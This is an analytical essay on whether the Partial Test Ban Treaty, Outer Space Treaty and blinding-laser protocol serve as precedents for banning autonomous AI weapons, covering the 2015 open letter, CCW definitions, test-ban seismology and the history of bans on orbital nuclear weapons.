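# The bans on nuclear weapons in space and on blinding lasers as precedents for banning AI weapons

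## The argument from the physicists' example

Once activated, autonomous weapon systems select and attack targets without further human action. On 28 July 2015, at the opening of an international AI conference in Buenos Aires, a group of AI and robotics researchers published an open letter asking for a ban on these weapons. Most of the letter concerns the danger of an arms race. Near the end, the researchers appeal to history, writing that chemists and biologists had backed bans on the weapons of their own fields and that, likewise, "most physicists supported the treaties banning space-based nuclear weapons and blinding laser weapons."

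Much of the argument depends on that half-sentence. If it is true and relevant, the people who know how to build a weapon can help the world decide not to have it, and AI researchers might do what physicists did.

### What the letter asked for

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was one of the letter's primary authors, according to Communications of the ACM (2015). Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, helped instigate it and did much of the public arguing for it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, helped organise it, as its president Max Tegmark wrote in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015). More than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed by 29 July.

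The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) argued that if one major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons, others would almost certainly follow. Autonomous weapons need no rare or expensive materials, so every large army could mass-produce them, and terrorists and dictators would eventually get them too. The letter called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control." Walsh hoped it would help the UN talks on the subject, which had met in Geneva that April.

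The open letter was a request to governments, not a pledge to refuse work. Russell told Communications of the ACM that a signatory could, in theory, consistently argue for a ban on AI weapons while developing them, for example to defend a country against an unprovoked AI attack.

The letter also left its key terms open. It describes autonomous weapons as ones that "select and engage targets without human intervention" and gives some examples. It includes armed quadcopters that hunt for people who fit set criteria, but excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones because humans make the targeting decisions. It doesn't define what makes a weapon offensive or how much human control is meaningful. Walsh said this was deliberate: "By not being precise now, we leave open room for the bargaining" that diplomats always do at the last minute. He conceded that "fire and forget" weapons, which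 need no guidance from the operator after launch, already sound a lot like autonomy. The vagueness may have been sensible diplomacy, but it makes the signatures harder to interpret, since two people could sign with different weapons in mind.

The words about physicists can also be misread, because "space-based" describes only the nuclear weapons. The blinding lasers that states banned in 1995 are battlefield weapons that soldiers would aim at people's eyes. No treaty in force bans lasers in space as such. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, but lasers are not usually counted as weapons of mass destruction. The ABM Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles, did bar space-based defences, but the United States left it in 2002.

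### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument from the physicists' example needs all of the following:

1. Most of the people able to make the weapon supported the ban.
2. Their support helped to bring the ban about.
3. The ban worked.
4. AI researchers likewise oppose AI weapons.
5. AI weapons are like the banned weapons in the respects that made those bans work.

The letter contains only part of this. It says that physicists supported the two treaties. It also says that making AI weapons does not appeal to most AI researchers, and that they would not like the field's reputation to suffer because somebody else made them. It describes the chemical and biological bans as successful but does not say the same of the space and laser treaties.

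Walsh supplied that step himself. Introducing the letter in The Conversation, he wrote that because of the blinding-laser ban no arms manufacturer sells such lasers, and that there are no victims to care for. Soon afterwards, he replied to the philosopher Jai Galliott, who doubted that UN bans achieve anything. In that reply, *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*, also in The Conversation, he listed the bans on blinding lasers and on nuclear weapons in space among the UN's clear successes. However, the absence of these weapons doesn't prove that the bans caused it, since armies also do without weapons they never much wanted. Walsh also wrote in his reply that the United States and China had both developed blinding lasers before the ban, which supports his case because it shows that somebody wanted them enough to pay for the work.

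The letter does not say that physicists' support influenced the treaties, yet the example has little force unless it did. If governments had already settled the matter among themselves, the physicists' approval would reflect well on their judgement, but AI researchers could learn nothing from it about what their own approval would achieve. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, summarised the letter as saying that physicists, like chemists and biologists, had no interest in building such weapons and therefore supported the treaties. The letter does not claim this about physicists, and it hardly could, since physicists had built the nuclear weapons in question.

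Walsh thought a ban would attach enough stigma and consequences to a weapon that regular armies would avoid it and arms companies would not sell it. Terrorists would then have to build their own. He did not expect a ban to remove the underlying technology. Surgeons correct eyesight with the same kind of laser technology that could blind a soldier, and he thought a few lines of code would turn a self-driving car into an offensive weapon. The comparison therefore holds only if stigma and a lack of sellers can restrain autonomous weapons as well as they restrained blinding lasers. The letter's remark about cheap materials is a reason to worry about that, at least where the comparison is with nuclear weapons.

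The case for a ban could hold even if all of these premises are false, because the letter bases it on the outcome of an arms race. The letter uses the physicists' example to suggest that a ban is achievable and that it is normal for scientists to ask for one.

### What a treaty can forbid, and whom it binds

A treaty binds only the states that join it. A government usually joins in two steps. It first signs, which shows that it intends to join and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It then ratifies, often after a vote in the national legislature, and takes on the full obligations. The treaty enters into force once enough states have consented, which can take years. Governments adopted the blinding-laser ban in October 1995, for example, and it took effect in July 1998. A state can generally leave a treaty by giving notice, which is a year for the Outer Space Treaty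 and was six months for the ABM Treaty.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN framework treaty of 1980, restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, which are treaties attached to the main one. Each state chooses which protocols to accept, with a minimum of two. The blinding-laser ban is Protocol IV. The talks that Walsh wanted to advance take place under the same convention.

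Those talks operate by consensus, so any state can block a decision. In November 2026, opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers kept the 128 parties from authorising negotiations on a binding treaty, as Jurist reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Even a text adopted by consensus may commit states to little. Two months earlier, as government experts were about to adopt a set of draft elements, Türkiye's delegate said the country would join the consensus on the understanding that the text created no new legal obligations, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

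Bans also differ in which acts they forbid. A treaty may forbid some of these acts and permit others: testing a weapon, possessing it, stationing it somewhere, selling it or using it. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but it allows them underground and does not restrict the weapons themselves. The Outer Space Treaty forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit but not owning them. Protocol IV forbids the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind permanently, but it allows states to stockpile them.

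The draft texts on autonomous weapons combine several kinds of ban. The *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), prohibits the use of systems that cannot comply with the laws of war. States are also to refrain from making, stockpiling or transferring such systems, except for the few they need for training and for developing countermeasures. Any autonomous weapon that an army can use lawfully stays legal under this wording, which is much less than the 2015 signatories had asked for.

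How well the parties to a treaty can verify one another's compliance depends heavily on what the treaty bans. Other states can detect a nuclear explosion in the open air with satellites and radiation sensors, which diplomats call national technical means. They can also track an object in orbit, though it is harder to tell what is inside it. Whether a drone waits for a human's approval before it fires may depend only on its software, which can differ between two drones that look identical.

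### Which weapons are autonomous

Eleven years after the letter, governments have narrowed the question that it left open without quite closing it.

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon system broadly, as one that can "select and engage targets" after activation with no further intervention by an operator. This includes systems that a human supervises and could override, as Conn noted in *The Problem of Defining Autonomous Weapons* (2016). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same words. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) explains that once a person activates the weapon, it applies force when its sensors detect heat, shape, movement or some other signal that matches a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore cannot know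 beforehand who or what it will hit, or exactly when and where, as the ICRC (2026) stressed again in a later edition. Under these definitions, autonomous weapons have existed for a long time. They include landmines and the close-in guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles, neither of which needs AI.

Other governments have defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that no weapon yet qualifies. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) collected twelve official definitions in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Britain counted only systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction." France said in its definition that such weapons do not currently exist. In 2018 China listed five characteristics, including that nobody can stop the device once it has started and that it kills regardless of the target. Few armies would want such a weapon,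 so China would give up very little by banning it. The Chinese military's 2011 definition was far wider, and covered weapons that use AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy targets automatically. Taddeo and Blanchard object that a ban on hypothetical machines would not cover the ones that states are actually developing.

Even the verb "select" is ambiguous. Heather Roff, a researcher whom Conn interviewed, asked whether the Pentagon meant "select" or merely "detect". In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sari (2026) illustrated the problem with a case in which an operator tells a weapon to find enemy vehicles of a certain description, and the weapon finds one. If selecting includes choosing the category, the operator and the weapon selected the target together. If it means only picking out the particular vehicle, the weapon selected the target alone, but then the definition ignores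 the operator's contribution.

On 4 September 2026 the expert group adopted by consensus a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) explains that it covers any combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result and no intervention by a human operating the system. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair put on record that the test is what a system can do, not what its makers designed it for. The group had considered wording based on purpose but had not adopted it.

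Protocol IV applies to lasers *specifically designed* to blind, so armies can keep rangefinders and other lasers that might injure an eye by accident. Defining autonomous weapons by their capability would cover much more equipment. Sari, who also wrote the EJIL: Talk! analysis, warned that such a definition could include sensors and computers in a military network merely because they might contribute to a strike. A state gives up more by accepting a ban that covers more equipment.

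The capability test also drops the letter's distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. Walsh had relied on that distinction when Galliott objected that such weapons already existed, replying that the Phalanx, a ship's gun used against missiles, was defensive and so outside the proposed ban. In the same reply, Walsh mentioned the SGR-A1, a sentry robot on the Korean border that he wrote could identify and kill people up to four kilometres away in its automatic mode. It is not obvious whether a border sentry is offensive or defensive.

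A workable definition still leaves open what to prohibit. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorsed the draft characterisation in August but criticised the accompanying rules for not banning systems that target people directly. The draft would thus regulate the letter's example, an armed quadcopter that hunts for people, but not ban it as such.

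### Weapons, frontier AI and the evidence

A ban on autonomous weapons would restrict how machines apply force, whether or not they contain any AI, while a ban on building frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) would restrict what anyone may train, regardless of its intended use. The Future of Life Institute has published appeals of both kinds. Its March 2023 letter asked AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.

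The 2015 signatories wanted a ban on AI weapons that would leave nearly all of their research alone, and they said openly that such weapons might provoke a public backlash against the field. A halt to frontier AI would stop the developers' main work. Physicists could oppose bombs in orbit without giving up physics, so even if the precedent is sound for AI weapons, it doesn't support a ban on frontier AI without further argument.

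Several kinds of evidence bear on the five premises. The record of each treaty can show who pressed for it and what states did afterwards, but only indirectly what they would have done without it. Petitions leave out everyone who declined to sign. Surveys with a proper sample are better evidence of what "most" researchers think, though respondents may still accept jobs that conflict with their stated opinions. Comparisons across many weapons can identify what successful bans have in common, but there are few cases and the likely causes tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. Formal models show when a ban would hold under given assumptions, such as the chance of detecting a violation, but those assumptions still have to be checked against evidence. The AI weapons talks are the closest to a direct test of whether states will accept such a ban, but they are unfinished.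 The experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and the parties have yet to decide whether it will be binding.

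## The Partial Test Ban Treaty: scientists divided, testing moved underground

The 2015 letter's phrase about space-based nuclear weapons best fits the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. But thousands of scientists had campaigned for an earlier agreement, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which bans nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Because so many scientists publicly argued for or against a test ban, it is a good case for testing whether a weapon's makers supported a ban on it and what their support achieved.

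### Fallout in milk and teeth

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test called Bravo, with the force of 15 million tons of TNT, contaminated a Japanese fishing boat. One man died and several others fell seriously ill. Later that year debris from a Soviet test fell on part of Japan. Many physicians and biologists warned that such tests would spread radioactive material worldwide, and fallout became the first argument for a test ban, as Richards and Zavales recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996).

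Strontium-90, a component of fallout, is chemically similar to calcium and follows it through the food chain. Rain and snow carry it to the ground, plants absorb it from the soil, cows eat the plants, and children drink the milk while their bones and teeth are forming. Milk supplied about half of the strontium-90 in the human diet, according to *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet by the Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and other citizens in St. Louis. In 1958 the biochemist Herman Kalckar suggested in *Nature* that milk teeth could show how much strontium-90 children had absorbed, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. The committee began collecting teeth that December.

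The survey eventually gathered more than 300,000 baby teeth. Children born in St. Louis in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950. The UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Cold War cache of 100,000 baby teeth provides unique opportunity* states that the findings reached Kennedy and the Senate and led to the treaty. They could not have known the fifty-fold figure then, because children born in 1963 did not start losing their baby teeth until about 1969. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*, a physician, Eric Reiss, did present tooth results to the Senate in favour of the treaty, but those must have come from older children. The Senate took up the treaty only after three governments had signed it, so the survey probably did more to alarm parents and help ratification than to shape the negotiations.

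The best-known campaigner was Linus Pauling, who had won the Nobel Prize in chemistry in 1954. In remarks preserved in Suffolk University's *Dr. Linus Pauling, November 16, 1958* (2009), he estimated that testing one large bomb would kill 15,000 unborn children. He also estimated that each year of testing would probably kill about 15,000 people then living, through leukaemia, bone cancer and other diseases. Edward Teller, a physicist who promoted the development of new nuclear weapons, answered that smoking shortened lives far more than fallout did. Both men could have been right, because a tiny risk to each person can still kill thousands when everyone alive is exposed to it.

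On 13 January 1958 Pauling submitted a petition to the United Nations calling for an immediate international agreement to stop nuclear tests. The copy in his papers at Oregon State University lists Pauling "and 9234 Other Scientists." The number of signatories later reached 11,021 from 49 countries, including more than 200 from the Soviet Union, according to Time magazine.

These numbers, though impressive, do not show what most physicists thought. Pauling was a chemist, and the four Harvard signatories named in The Harvard Crimson's *University Professors Sign Petition Seeking End to Nuclear Tests* were a physicist, an astronomer, a biologist and a mathematician. Time pointed out that the petition also had no provision for inspection. Kenneth Thimann, the Harvard biologist, thought that any breach "could be readily observed." He was right about explosions in the open air, but experts argued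 about underground ones for the next five years.

### Physicists on both sides

*Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, by the historian Barth, describes the opponents of a ban as a "politically influential minority" of physicists around Teller and Ernest Lawrence. Both men belonged to the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California. President Eisenhower's Science Advisory Committee, whose members included the physicist Hans Bethe, supported a ban. If Barth is right, most physicists may well have favoured a ban, but agreement was much weaker among the people designing the bombs. This distinction matters because the first premise of the argument concerns the people able to make the weapon.

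People could also support a ban without objecting morally to the weapons. In April 1958 a government panel under Bethe reported that a test ban would pose little risk to the United States and bring large political advantages, while continued testing by both sides would quickly erode the American lead in weapons technology. Teller objected that the panel had ignored deliberate cheating. He compared the problem to a contest between bootlegger and police, in which he thought the bootlegger had a great advantage.

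The weapons laboratories had their own reasons to dislike fallout. Gerald Johnson, who ran Livermore's test programme, recalled waiting up to three weeks in 1956 for winds that would keep local fallout acceptable. On 19 September 1957 the United States fired a device called Rainier beneath the Nevada desert, the first nuclear explosion to keep all its radioactive products underground. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT. From then on, governments could end most fallout and continue testing by moving their tests underground.

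### What seismometers could detect

Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on how to monitor a ban before diplomats negotiated one. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, replied that experts could not solve a political problem, but he gave in. The Conference of Experts brought Western scientists together with scientists from the Soviet Union and its allies in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958.

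The experts found explosions in the air and the sea easy to detect. Explosions in the air produce sound waves, radio waves and radioactive debris, and those in the sea send sound through the water. But a deep underground explosion can be detected at a distance only by its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

The experts had one accepted way of telling underground explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the first wave should move the ground upwards at every distant station. In an earthquake, the first movement should be downwards at some stations. The method therefore needs several stations that can each record the first movement clearly, and background noise may hide that movement if the event is small. The experts had seismic records from only one underground nuclear test, Rainier, to base their estimates on.

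Two American physicists calculated that about 650 stations could identify 90 per cent of events of one kiloton or more. The Soviet delegation wanted 100 to 110 control posts. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships, which would identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. That would leave 20 to 100 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton bomb. An inspection team would have to search 40 to 80 square miles for each one, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*.

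The agreement broke down before the winter ended. In January 1959 American negotiators announced that new underground tests in Nevada had produced weaker signals than expected. They now thought the proposed network would be reliable only for explosions above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China alone might have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that looked like five-kiloton explosions.

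Scientists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had worked on concealing tests at Teller's suggestion, and they then put forward the "big hole" theory. They calculated that if a bomb exploded in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of being permanently crushed. This could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, so a bomb twenty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima might go undetected.

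Another technical meeting in late 1959 made the division worse. The two sides drew different lines through the data on how an explosion's yield *Y*, in kilotons, relates to its seismic magnitude *M*:

- American scientists: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet scientists: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

For a one-kiloton explosion, the American formula gives a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviet formula gives 4.2. The formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons, so the disagreement mattered mainly for small explosions. Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so a one-kiloton test would be hidden among some 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide at the American value, compared with 3,000 at the Soviet value.

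Barth found that every scientist at the meeting took his own country's side, whatever he thought of a test ban. Bethe, who wanted a ban, and Albert Latter of RAND, who did not, presented the case for the cavity theory together. The records show no orders to distort the science, and the data were sparse enough for each side to defend its reading honestly. Scientists who agree that a weapon should be banned may therefore still disagree about whether anyone can enforce the ban.

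Later evidence favoured the optimists on the main point. Richards and Zavales explain that by the early 1970s, the number of Soviet and Chinese earthquakes that could not be told apart from five-kiloton explosions was clearly about zero a year. They judge that by the end of the 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. The cavity theory was sound in principle but hard to use. An American project budgeted $3.2 million for a cavity to hold an explosion of only 100 tons. By 1965 it had spent more than that and had not begun digging.

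### The deal of July 1963

Inspectors would have to visit the site of any event that seismometers could not identify, and the two sides never agreed on how many visits to allow. The United States asked for about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory in 1960. The Soviet Union, which feared espionage, offered three in 1961. By the winter of 1962–63 the Americans had lowered their request to between eight and ten, and the Soviets were offering two or three.

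The obvious way to avoid the dispute was to leave underground tests out of the ban. Eisenhower had proposed such a ban in April 1959, covering the oceans and the atmosphere up to 50 kilometres. Khrushchev rejected it because the Americans could go on testing underground and in space. An informal halt to testing began in late 1958 and lasted until the Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961. More nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year. One of them, Starfish Prime, was an American explosion in space. In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered two draft treaties, one comprehensive and one partial, and the Soviet Union turned both down.

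Two months later the crisis over Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and both became more willing to compromise. One idea they discussed came from scientists at the Pugwash conferences, which grew out of a 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein and brought together researchers from East and West. At the London conference in 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, soon nicknamed black boxes. The Soviet government took up the idea and offered to let international staff help install the stations. But the Americans wanted at least seven on Soviet soil, and the Soviets would accept only three. The talks ended on 31 January 1963 without a deal.

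On 2 July Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and for the first time he did not insist on ending underground tests as well. Negotiations opened in Moscow on 15 July. The American team included one seismologist and tried to arrange a meeting with Soviet colleagues, but heard that they were all away or unavailable. By 25 July the negotiators had a text almost identical to the Western partial draft of 1962.

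The treaty has five short articles, which the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* reproduces:

- Article I bans any nuclear explosion, whether or not it tests a weapon, in the three environments. It also bans an underground explosion if radioactive debris spreads beyond the country's borders, and it forbids parties to encourage or take part in banned explosions elsewhere.
- Article II lets a majority of the parties amend the treaty, provided that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all agree.
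- Article III opens the treaty to every state.
- Article IV makes it permanent, but allows a party to leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests.
- Article V deals with the official copies.

The treaty provides for no inspectors, monitoring stations or organisation to run them. The parties relied on national technical means, their own instruments outside one another's territory. An American panel had concluded in 1962 that tests in the atmosphere and the oceans could be detected adequately, but that tests in outer space would be difficult to detect. The governments accepted a weaker check in space than they had demanded underground.

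### What the Senate wanted in return

Kennedy believed that the Senate would consent to the treaty only if the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, and most of the scientific community endorsed it. The chiefs made their support conditional on four safeguards: an extensive programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing quickly, and better detection of foreign tests. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force said he would probably have recommended against the treaty had it still been only a proposal. The other three chiefs would probably still have supported it, according to a press report of August 1963, *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty*.

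Teller told the senators that signing the treaty had been a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists listed him as one of three main opponents at the hearings, along with Lewis Strauss, the former head of the Atomic Energy Commission, and John Foster, who then directed the Livermore laboratory. One senator oversimplified this in the debate, claiming that Teller was the only witness who thought the risks outweighed the advantages (congressional record, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1963). Foster's public opposition came when weapons developers' opinions counted most.

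The Foreign Relations Committee approved the treaty by 16 votes to 1, although Time reported that several of the 16 reserved the right to change their minds. A separate Senate subcommittee on military preparedness warned of "serious—perhaps even formidable" military and technical disadvantages. On 24 September the full Senate gave its consent by 80 votes to 19, well above the two-thirds required. The treaty took effect on 10 October.

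### Whether the scientists brought it about

*Once More Into the Breach* (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021) says that the thousands of scientists around Pauling gave technical support to the public's desire to end atmospheric testing, and that this "helped enable" the treaty. The three founded a coalition to organise physicists for arms control, so they have an interest in crediting scientists, though their claim is modest. Barth gives more weight to the Cuban crisis, which he says moved both sides to make a concentrated effort.

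The crisis explains the treaty's timing better than its content. The Western draft that became the treaty was two months older than the crisis, and Eisenhower's proposal was more than three years older. Fear of war was a reason to sign a treaty, but fallout explains why the treaty banned tests in the open air. In the spring of 1962, after the large American and Soviet test series, radioactivity had risen markedly around the world, and several scientists proposed measures to protect milk. The campaigners had spent years teaching the public what measurements of radioactivity meant.

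The governments' military interests had shifted too. American strategy was moving from massive retaliation towards strikes on Soviet weapons, which made very large warheads less useful and atmospheric tests less necessary. Both superpowers had also just finished huge test series and could continue testing underground. Pauling's petition had asked for an end to all tests, but the governments gave up only those they needed least.

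Scientists' support was probably a cause of the treaty, but not a sufficient one. The best evidence that it mattered is Kennedy's belief that he needed scientists' support to get the treaty through the Senate. Scientific opposition also had an effect, because doubts about seismology, some badly exaggerated, helped keep underground tests out of the ban. The weapons programmes then moved their tests underground. But these doubts cannot fully explain the lack of a comprehensive ban, because governments did not conclude one until 1996, more than 25 years after monitoring had become good enough by the standard of 1963. Even in 1963, Congress seemed unlikely to approve a comprehensive ban, however many inspections the negotiators agreed on.

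### What stopped and what continued

By the usual tallies, states carried out roughly 180 nuclear tests in 1962, about 120 of them above ground. In 1964 they carried out about 60, all underground except the test of China's first bomb. China and France had refused to join the treaty. France resumed atmospheric testing in 1966 and stopped in 1974, while China continued until 1980. Together they set off more than 60 atmospheric explosions after 1963. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union never again openly tested in the atmosphere, in outer space or underwater.

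Strontium-90 in children's teeth rose throughout the years of large atmospheric tests and fell sharply after the ban, as did levels in bones and milk, according to *Strontium-90 in baby teeth as a basis for estimating U.S. cancer deaths* (2023). The treaty may not account for the whole decline, since the superpowers had paused testing before, but it has held for more than sixty years. The earlier pause lasted less than three years and ended in the largest burst of nuclear explosions in history.

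Weapons development went on much as before. Six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, about one a week, and Richards and Zavales conclude that the treaty did not constrain the superpowers' programmes. The Nuclear Museum quotes the US State Department's acknowledgement that the treaty "did not have much practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons." The museum also cites the historian Richard Rhodes, who thinks the treaty did help to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, because underground tests cost much more.

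The ban therefore succeeded as a public health measure but failed to stop new weapons, because it allowed testing to continue underground. Stopping new weapons was what the 2015 signatories wanted from a ban on autonomous ones.

### The threat to resume testing

The Partial Test Ban Treaty is still in force, but the current dispute is about the underground tests it permits. In January 1991 its parties met to consider extending it to all tests, and the United States made clear it would block any such amendment, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Negotiators then wrote a separate Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. In 1996 the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, failed to adopt it, so its supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026). By September 2026, 179 states had ratified it,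 as Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reported, but it cannot take effect until nine specific states ratify, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

In late 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant explosions or missile flights (Lewis and Stein, 2025, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*). The Department of Energy is responsible for testing the warheads. Russia threatened to resume testing too. Trump accused Russia and China of testing secretly, which both deny (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*). An American nuclear explosion would be the country's first since 1992. It would not breach the 1963 treaty if it took place underground and its debris stayed within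 the country's borders.

Washington's allegation that China set off a very small explosion at the Lop Nur test site in June 2020 has revived the arguments of 1959. The monitoring data are inconclusive, and nobody can order a short-notice inspection until the comprehensive treaty takes effect, as the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) explains. On 30 September 2026 the US nuclear weapons agency set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of low-yield tests (NNSA, 2026). The blast imitated a nuclear explosion muffled by a cavity, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026). A week later, Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026) reported that the two governments were discussing letting each other's representatives visit their nuclear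 sites.

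## The Outer Space Treaty: nuclear weapons in orbit from 1962 to 2026

The Partial Test Ban Treaty stopped its parties from exploding nuclear weapons in space but still let them keep such weapons there, which the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids. No country is publicly known to have ever put a nuclear weapon in orbit, which is a good record for a ban almost sixty years old. But states had few reasons to want such a weapon in 1967, and Russia may have stronger reasons now. In November 2026 German media reported that Russia could launch a nuclear-armed satellite before the end of the year.

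### The case against bombs in orbit

A bomb released from a satellite stays in orbit because it is still moving at nearly eight kilometres a second, so fast that the Earth's surface curves away beneath it as it falls. To reach the ground, it needs a rocket to slow it down, and it then lands thousands of kilometres further along its path.

Soviet planners still saw advantages in orbital weapons at the start of the missile age. According to *Taking LEO Off the Board* (Stein, 2026), a study of Soviet and Russian plans for war in low Earth orbit, they expected such a weapon to have unlimited range, be able to attack from two directions and follow a path the defender could not predict. It would also give less warning. An intercontinental missile flies in a high arc that radars can detect from far away, while an orbital bomb could stay low and approach the United States from the south, which few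 American radars covered.

The drawbacks of putting bombs in orbit were mostly practical. Firing the braking rocket one second early or late moves the point of impact by about seven kilometres. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in roughly 90 minutes, but the planet turns beneath it. It therefore passes near any particular target only a few times a day, while a missile in a silo is always the same distance from its target. To be able to strike at any time, a state would need many bombs in orbit and would have to pay to launch and replace them all.

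Bombs in orbit would also be harder to control and keep safe than missiles in silos, which soldiers can guard and technicians can repair. An orbiting bomb would depend for years on radio links and on electronics that nobody could reach. If it failed in a low orbit, it would eventually fall, perhaps on a neutral country. In a crisis, its owner might feel pressure to use it before an enemy destroyed it.

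According to *Origins of U.S. Space Policy*, in 1946 engineers at Project RAND, which later became the RAND Corporation, ruled out using satellites to carry weapons, eleven years before the first satellite launch. Physicists and engineers therefore had technical reasons to dislike orbital bombs long before diplomats discussed a ban.

### Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962 (the evening of 8 July in Hawaii) the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific. People in Hawaii, almost 900 miles away, saw an artificial aurora. The explosion damaged at least eight of the 24 satellites that were in orbit or went up in the following weeks, according to *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (Huber, 2026).

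Most of those satellites were far from the explosion. A nuclear explosion leaves radioactive fragments that give off fast electrons, and the Earth's magnetic field traps many of these electrons. A trapped electron spirals along a magnetic field line until the stronger field near one of the poles turns it back. It then bounces between the hemispheres while drifting around the planet, so the electrons from a single explosion spread into a belt around the Earth.

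The Starfish Prime nuclear test added about 10²⁹ electrons to the inner Van Allen belt, a natural zone of trapped radiation, and raised the number of electrons there by several orders of magnitude, according to *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons* (Danagoulian, 2025). Large regions of space remained hostile to spacecraft for five years. A satellite whose orbit crosses the belt receives a dose of radiation at each crossing. The electrons gradually weaken its solar cells and damage its circuits, so it may fail weeks after the explosion.

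*Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) traces the treaty to the recognition that nuclear weapons in orbit threaten every satellite at once. That was probably one motive, but it can't have been the only one. President Eisenhower had proposed a ban in 1960, two years before the test, and in 1962 a committee of American officials still advised against a ban.

### How the ban lost its inspectors

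Eisenhower had wanted the United Nations to verify compliance. By 1962 this had become awkward for the United States, which was launching spy satellites and kept secret even the existence of the agency responsible for them, the National Reconnaissance Office. Foreign inspectors near American spacecraft might discover their purpose.

President Kennedy had a secret committee from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA and the reconnaissance office study the problem. The committee unanimously opposed any ban on weapons in space. Its members feared that a ban would endanger the spy satellites, and they thought the United States could not detect a nuclear weapon in orbit. Kennedy rejected their advice. In July he questioned whether his government had to insist on inspection "on all subjects", and asked how well the country could detect orbital weapons with its own instruments.

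Porteous found in the declassified files that Soviet leaders disliked inspection as much as the Americans did. In September 1963 a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usachev, told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that Moscow had been "very wary" of inspection demands. Garthoff replied that Washington would make none. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, soon publicly proposed a joint declaration. On 8 October senior American officials settled the US position. Later that month the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884, which called on states not to put weapons of mass destruction in orbit but was not legally binding.

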